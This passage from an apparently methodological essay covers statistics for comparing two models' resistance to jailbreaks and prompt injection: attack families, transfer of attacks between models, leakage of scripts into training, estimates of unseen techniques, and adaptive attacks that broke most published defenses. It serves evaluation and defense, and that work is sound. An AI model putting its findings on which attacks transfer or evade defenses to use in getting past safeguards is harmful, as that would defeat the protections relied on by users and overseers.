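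Two indexes can use the same method and still not be comparable. A third-party page titled *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, built mostly on internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

A similar index for safety would be harder to justify. Models that are good at math also tend to be good at coding, so one capability score is a reasonable summary. But some safety benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests while others reward answering harmless ones, so they don't measure the same thing. An index limited to jailbreak benchmarks would be easier to justify if enough models had been tested on several of them with the same judge and number of attempts.

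A comparison would also have to account for duplication, because red-team benchmarks often borrow requests from each other. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) linked 148 capability benchmarks and then listed some of them again as if they were new. When every benchmark had equal weight, the duplicates moved models an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced the movement to 0.63 places. For attack scripts, the analyst could compare the requests and templates directly and count each shared one once.

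## Predicting success rates for attacks not in the benchmark

A buyer choosing between A and B usually cares more about the attacks people will send next year than about these 100 scripts. Future attacks can differ from the benchmark in four ways, and predicting success rates requires a different assumption for each.

| Unseen attack | Assumption behind a prediction | Method |
|---|---|---|
| New script from a known family | Its author varies the technique as the testers did | The family's own results, partially pooled |
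| New family from the same sources | Old and new families come from one pool | A prediction interval based on the spread between families |
| Technique invented later | It affects today's models as past inventions affected the models of their time | Results of older models on techniques published after their release |
| Attack adapted to the model | The test attacker searches as well as a real one | An adaptive attack with a stated budget |

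### New scripts from a known family

The easiest case is predicting results for more scripts of the same kind. For family 2, partial pooling gave an estimated gap of 36 points between A and B. If we take the variance estimates as exact, the 95% interval for the gap on new scripts from that family is roughly 16 to 56 points.

But attacks of "the same kind" can vary a lot, because many have adjustable settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple and colleagues tried 36 settings of one encoding attack on Mistral 7B. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, while the average across settings was 16%. A benchmark that used only the best setting would badly overstate how well a randomly chosen setting works.

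For every request, at least one of the 36 settings worked. Part of that 100% success rate comes from making 36 attempts at each request, and the study does not compare it with repeating the best setting 36 times.

Another attack refines its prompts over one to three rounds. Its best setting reached 69%, and the average was 39.7%. Most of this gap is because the average includes runs with fewer than three rounds. When every version had three rounds, the average was 59%.

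### A new family from the same sources

The interval for the average gap between A and B across many new families is −5 to +25 points. The gap in one new family is much harder to predict, because it also depends on how far that family lies from the average.

A *prediction interval* includes both sources of uncertainty. The estimated true variance between families is 0.0276 (a spread of about 17 points), and the variance of the estimated average is 0.0042. The interval is therefore

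10 ± 2.26 × 100 × √(0.0276 + 0.0042) points,

or about −30 to +50. Testing more families would narrow the interval for the average toward zero width, but the prediction interval would never become much narrower than −23 to +43 unless the true spread turned out to be smaller than 17 points.

For a repeat of the benchmark with ten new families of ten scripts each, the same method predicts an average gap between about −11 and +31 points. A second benchmark could therefore put A slightly ahead without contradicting the first.

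The success rate against a single model is even less predictable. A beta distribution with model A's average of 30% and correlation of 0.5 puts the rate for a new family anywhere from almost 0% to about 98%.

### Leaving out one family at a time

*Leave-one-family-out analysis* repeats the calculation without each family in turn, to show whether a result depends on any one of them.

| Families left out | Average gap in the rest (points) |
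|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Family 2 | 6 |
| Family 3 | 7 |
| Family 9 | 13 |
| Families 2 and 3 | 1 |

B stays ahead when any single family is removed, but removing both families 2 and 3 cuts its lead from 10 points to about 1. The 1-point figure isn't a better estimate than the 10-point one, because dropping the two families that most favor B is bound to shrink its lead. Dropping the highest and lowest families instead leaves a gap of 9 points. Still, B's advantage is mostly against two techniques, so its value to a buyer depends on whether real attackers use them.

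Uchibeke's payments benchmark has a more extreme example. Replaying an attacker's whole sequence of messages led to forbidden transfers about 14 times as often as replaying only the last message. Almost all the difference came from one attack category, which succeeded in 112 of 2,183 multi-turn runs and 1 of 2,184 single-turn runs. Without that category, the multi-turn rate was only about twice the single-turn rate (18 transfers against 9). Nearly all of that category's successes came from 103 attack attempts in eight sessions. Uchibeke rightly declines to generalize from this to multi-turn attacks as a whole.

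The invented data also show why analysts should test predictions by hiding whole families. Suppose an analyst predicts each script's outcome against A from the other nine scripts in its family. The average squared error is 0.13, compared with 0.21 for predicting 30% every time. If the analyst instead predicts each family from the other nine families, the error rises to 0.23, worse than the constant guess.

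Researchers who build attack detectors use the same design, with very different results. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and its detector caught 99.98% of the attacks from the omitted families with no false alarms. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) reports F1 scores of only 0.45 to 0.49 for another detector. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A good result shows that the omitted family resembled the others in whatever the detector measures, but a new family may not resemble them in that way.

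### From one model to another

An attack that works on several models is likely to work on a new one. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary et al., 2025) built a benchmark using four small open models. It ran existing attack methods on 200 HarmBench requests and selected the 500 prompts that worked on the most of those four models. On ten models not used to build the benchmark, these prompts had an average success rate of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for prompts chosen at random from the same pool.

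Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark was biased against the developers whose models helped build it. Removing all of one developer's models from the construction changed the success rates of that developer's other models by at most 1.6 points. When they rebuilt the benchmark from entirely different prompts, the two versions ordered about 4 of the 45 pairs of models differently. These results are encouraging for ranking new models, but they don't show how the models would do against new attack methods, because the same methods produced all the prompts.

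*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) predicts a new model's success rate from models that give similar responses. The study used 79 models and 2,622 attack prompts. With five prompts per new model, combining this method with a Rasch model and the observed success rate gave an average error of 10.8 points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone. That is accurate enough to decide which models to test first, but the error is as large as the gap between A and B.

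Individual attacks carry over from one model to another less reliably than these averages suggest. Jain and colleagues saved 62 attack sequences that succeeded against one of three models and replayed each one three times against all three. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time on the original model and 11.8% on the other two. In Uchibeke's multi-turn runs, 73 of 2,809 attacks got at least one of 14 models to make a forbidden transfer, and none worked on more than five.

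Such low transfer rates make it important to develop scripts on models outside the comparison. If testers wrote every script against A and the scripts transferred at the rates Jain and colleagues found, the scripts would succeed about 67% of the time against A and about 12% against B, even if the two models were equally vulnerable. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found the same bias in ordinary language tests. Questions selected for being hard for one model lowered that model's score most, and the ranking depended heavily on which model they used to select the questions. The MLCommons benchmark has a milder version of this problem, because the team also used one of the eight systems it tested to help choose attack settings.

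The bias can be much larger in one direction than the other. In Jain and colleagues' replays, sequences developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but those developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. According to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacks developed on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Scripts developed on a weak model can therefore make a stronger one look safer than it is.

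### Scripts that leak into training

A script loses its predictive value once a developer trains a model to refuse it. The result then measures how well the model learned to refuse that script, and the model may be much less resistant to similar attacks. Leaked scripts also cause the anchor drift that distorts links between benchmarks.

Keeping attack scripts private helps prevent overfitting to them, which is partly why the MLCommons team withholds its set. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software without most of the attack strings, but they gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on the open ones. Companies can use these attacks to improve their defenses, but a later model that resists them may still be vulnerable to new ones.

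Testers can check for leaks by writing a fresh variant of each old script, with the same technique and a similar request. Suppose the success rate against B is 20% on the old scripts and 35% on the fresh ones. The fresh scripts might be stronger, so the testers also run both sets on a model released before the benchmark existed. If the success rate against that older model rises only from 30% to 32%, about 13 points of B's apparent resistance probably come from familiarity with the old scripts.

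A model that refuses anything resembling a known jailbreak may resist every familiar technique but be vulnerable to a new one. Testers can look for this kind of refusal by applying the known techniques to harmless requests and counting how many the model refuses.

### How many attack types are still missing?

The *Good–Turing estimate* approximates the chance that the next attack uses a technique testers haven't seen. If s techniques appear exactly once in a log of n attacks, the estimate is s/n.

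To see why, suppose attackers use a technique with probability p. It appears exactly once among n attacks with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and adding over all techniques gives

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the expected probability that a new attack uses a technique missing from the first n − 1.

Suppose a company logs 200 attacks, each from a different attacker, and 12 techniques appear only once. The estimated share of future attacks that use unseen techniques is then 12/200, or 6%. If known techniques succeed 20% of the time against B, the overall success rate should be between 18.8% (if unseen techniques never work) and 24.8% (if they always do).

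The related Good–Toulmin estimate, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) describes, predicts how many new techniques will appear in further attacks. If the log grows by a fraction t, the estimate is

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …,

where Φₖ is the number of techniques seen exactly k times. With 12 techniques seen once, 5 twice and 2 three times, another 100 attacks should reveal about five new techniques. The estimate becomes unstable when the log more than doubles, because the later terms then grow instead of shrinking.

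Both estimates assume independent draws from one unchanging population, which a benchmark does not provide. The invented data have ten scripts in every family, so no family appears only once, and Good–Turing puts the chance of an unseen family at zero. That zero results entirely from the decision to write ten scripts per family. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the method to software defects and warns against using a curated list in place of records of what users encountered.

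Logs of real attacks can also give a misleading estimate of zero if the categories are too broad. Uchibeke's software sorted 4,371 attacks into ten categories, including one for anything it didn't recognize. The rarest category had four attacks, so the Good–Turing estimate would again be zero, however many new ideas the attackers had. A technique that only one attacker found can also look common if that attacker repeats it, so it is safer to count each technique once per attacker.

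The estimate s/n is conservative only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it fell below the true value in 47% of samples.

### Techniques invented later

Good–Turing can account for rare techniques that already exist, but not for techniques that nobody has invented yet, because those cannot appear in today's log. Attackers also change which techniques they use. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a collection of 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023, describes how people discover a jailbreak, share it and then use it on a large scale. A technique that appears once in March may dominate by June.

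The best available guide is how earlier models did against techniques published after their release. A tester can keep old models with downloadable weights, run each new technique on them and record the success rates. But people mostly publish techniques that worked on something, so these records predict the success rate of the next published technique, which will be higher than the rate for everything attackers try.

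A company can also check whether its predictions still apply. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that signals when incoming attacks no longer resemble those from known sources. The company could use this signal to decide when to test again, but not to measure how vulnerable its model is.

### Attacks adapted to the model

An adaptive attacker studies a model's responses and changes the attack until it works. Several studies have compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defenses. Many of these defenses are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads.

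Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They tuned automated searches to each defense and held a competition for human attackers. The success rate was above 90% for most of the defenses. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) broke all eight defenses it tested.

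In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), red teamers developed attacks on some of an agent's tasks and tested them on others, so the result can't come from fitting the attack to the test tasks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) ran adaptive jailbreaks on HarmBench against fixed defenses. The main exception is *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which tested Progent, a defense that restricts an agent's actions from outside the model.

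| Study | Target | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Two defenses based on prompts | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| CAISI | Agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| *Self-Evolving Defense* | A guard on HarmBench | Near 0% | About 33% |
| *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* | Agent protected by Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% |

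The Progent result may mean that outside restrictions are harder to get around, but the paper cautions that its single handmade attack may have been weak. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows how easily that can happen, since the adaptive version of an attack did worse than the ordinary one in 8 of 24 comparisons. A real attacker could have used the ordinary version in those cases, so a fair estimate of the threat would use the higher of the two success rates.

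Different adaptive tests can also produce very different success rates against the same defense. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% against a group of defenses that includes MetaSecAlign, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached. The lower rates come from 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, which should have raised the rates.

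Adaptive attackers usually get many attempts, so part of their advantage could come from repetition alone. Jain and colleagues tested this on three scenarios by giving every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the model's responses succeeded in 13 of 36 battles, while those that couldn't succeeded in none, so learning from the responses clearly mattered in these scenarios.

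In the main experiment, success rates against three models rose from between 0% and 1% after one round to between 7.9% and 16.8% after 15, and were still rising. Each combination of scenario, attacker and defender had only five battles. If the attacker fails in all five, the 95% interval for the success rate still reaches 43%, so the results for single combinations are too uncertain to predict much.

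### Why reweighting can't bound an adaptive attacker

An analyst might hope to account for adaptive attackers by giving the strongest scripts more weight. If script i has weight wᵢ, the reweighted success rate is

Σ wᵢyᵢ, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1.

Reweighting the results works if attackers use known scripts in a different mix. But it can't help with model E, which withstood all 100 scripts, because every yᵢ is zero and so every weighting gives 0%. A filter that blocks only these exact 100 texts would also score 0% under every weighting, yet an attacker could beat it by changing a word. A very secure model and this filter have the same outcomes on the 100 scripts, so no calculation based on those outcomes can distinguish them.

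For A and B, putting all the weight on a script that works gives 100% for both models, which doesn't help either. Fixed scripts do provide a lower bound on an attacker's success rate, because an attacker who has them can do at least as well as the best one.

A real case comes close to the imaginary filter. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, the safest of the ten held-out models was a version of Llama 3 8B trained with a defense called circuit breakers, against which only 7% of attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted an attack to this defense and reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench.

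An upper bound on success rates has to come from something that limits every attack, such as software that checks an agent's actions. Uchibeke tested a check, developed by his own company, that blocks payments to unapproved recipients whatever the model requests. With this check in place, none of 69,297 runs sent money to an unapproved recipient. The bound holds only if the software and its settings are correct, and it covers only the actions the software checks.

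### What fixed scripts are still good for

Fixed scripts remain the right tool for *regression testing*, which checks whether an update has broken a defense that used to work. The scripts don't need to represent other attacks, because regression testing concerns only those scripts. If a new version of B fails on ten scripts that the old version reliably withstood, the developer has something to fix.

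Benchmark results also measure protection against people who copy attacks from the internet, who may far outnumber skilled attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can be worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks, even though a determined attacker gets past them.

Fixed scripts also make it easier to compare models fairly. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the overall success rate was 5% when GPT-5.4 was the attacker and 17% when Claude Opus 4.6 was. The choice of attacker mattered at least as much as the choice of defender. Dziemian and colleagues found success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across their 13 models, but participants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

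An adaptive comparison of A and B should therefore give the same attackers the same number of attempts and the same access to each model. It should also use several attackers, because the result now depends on which attackers were sampled, and three attackers support a general claim no better than three attack families do.
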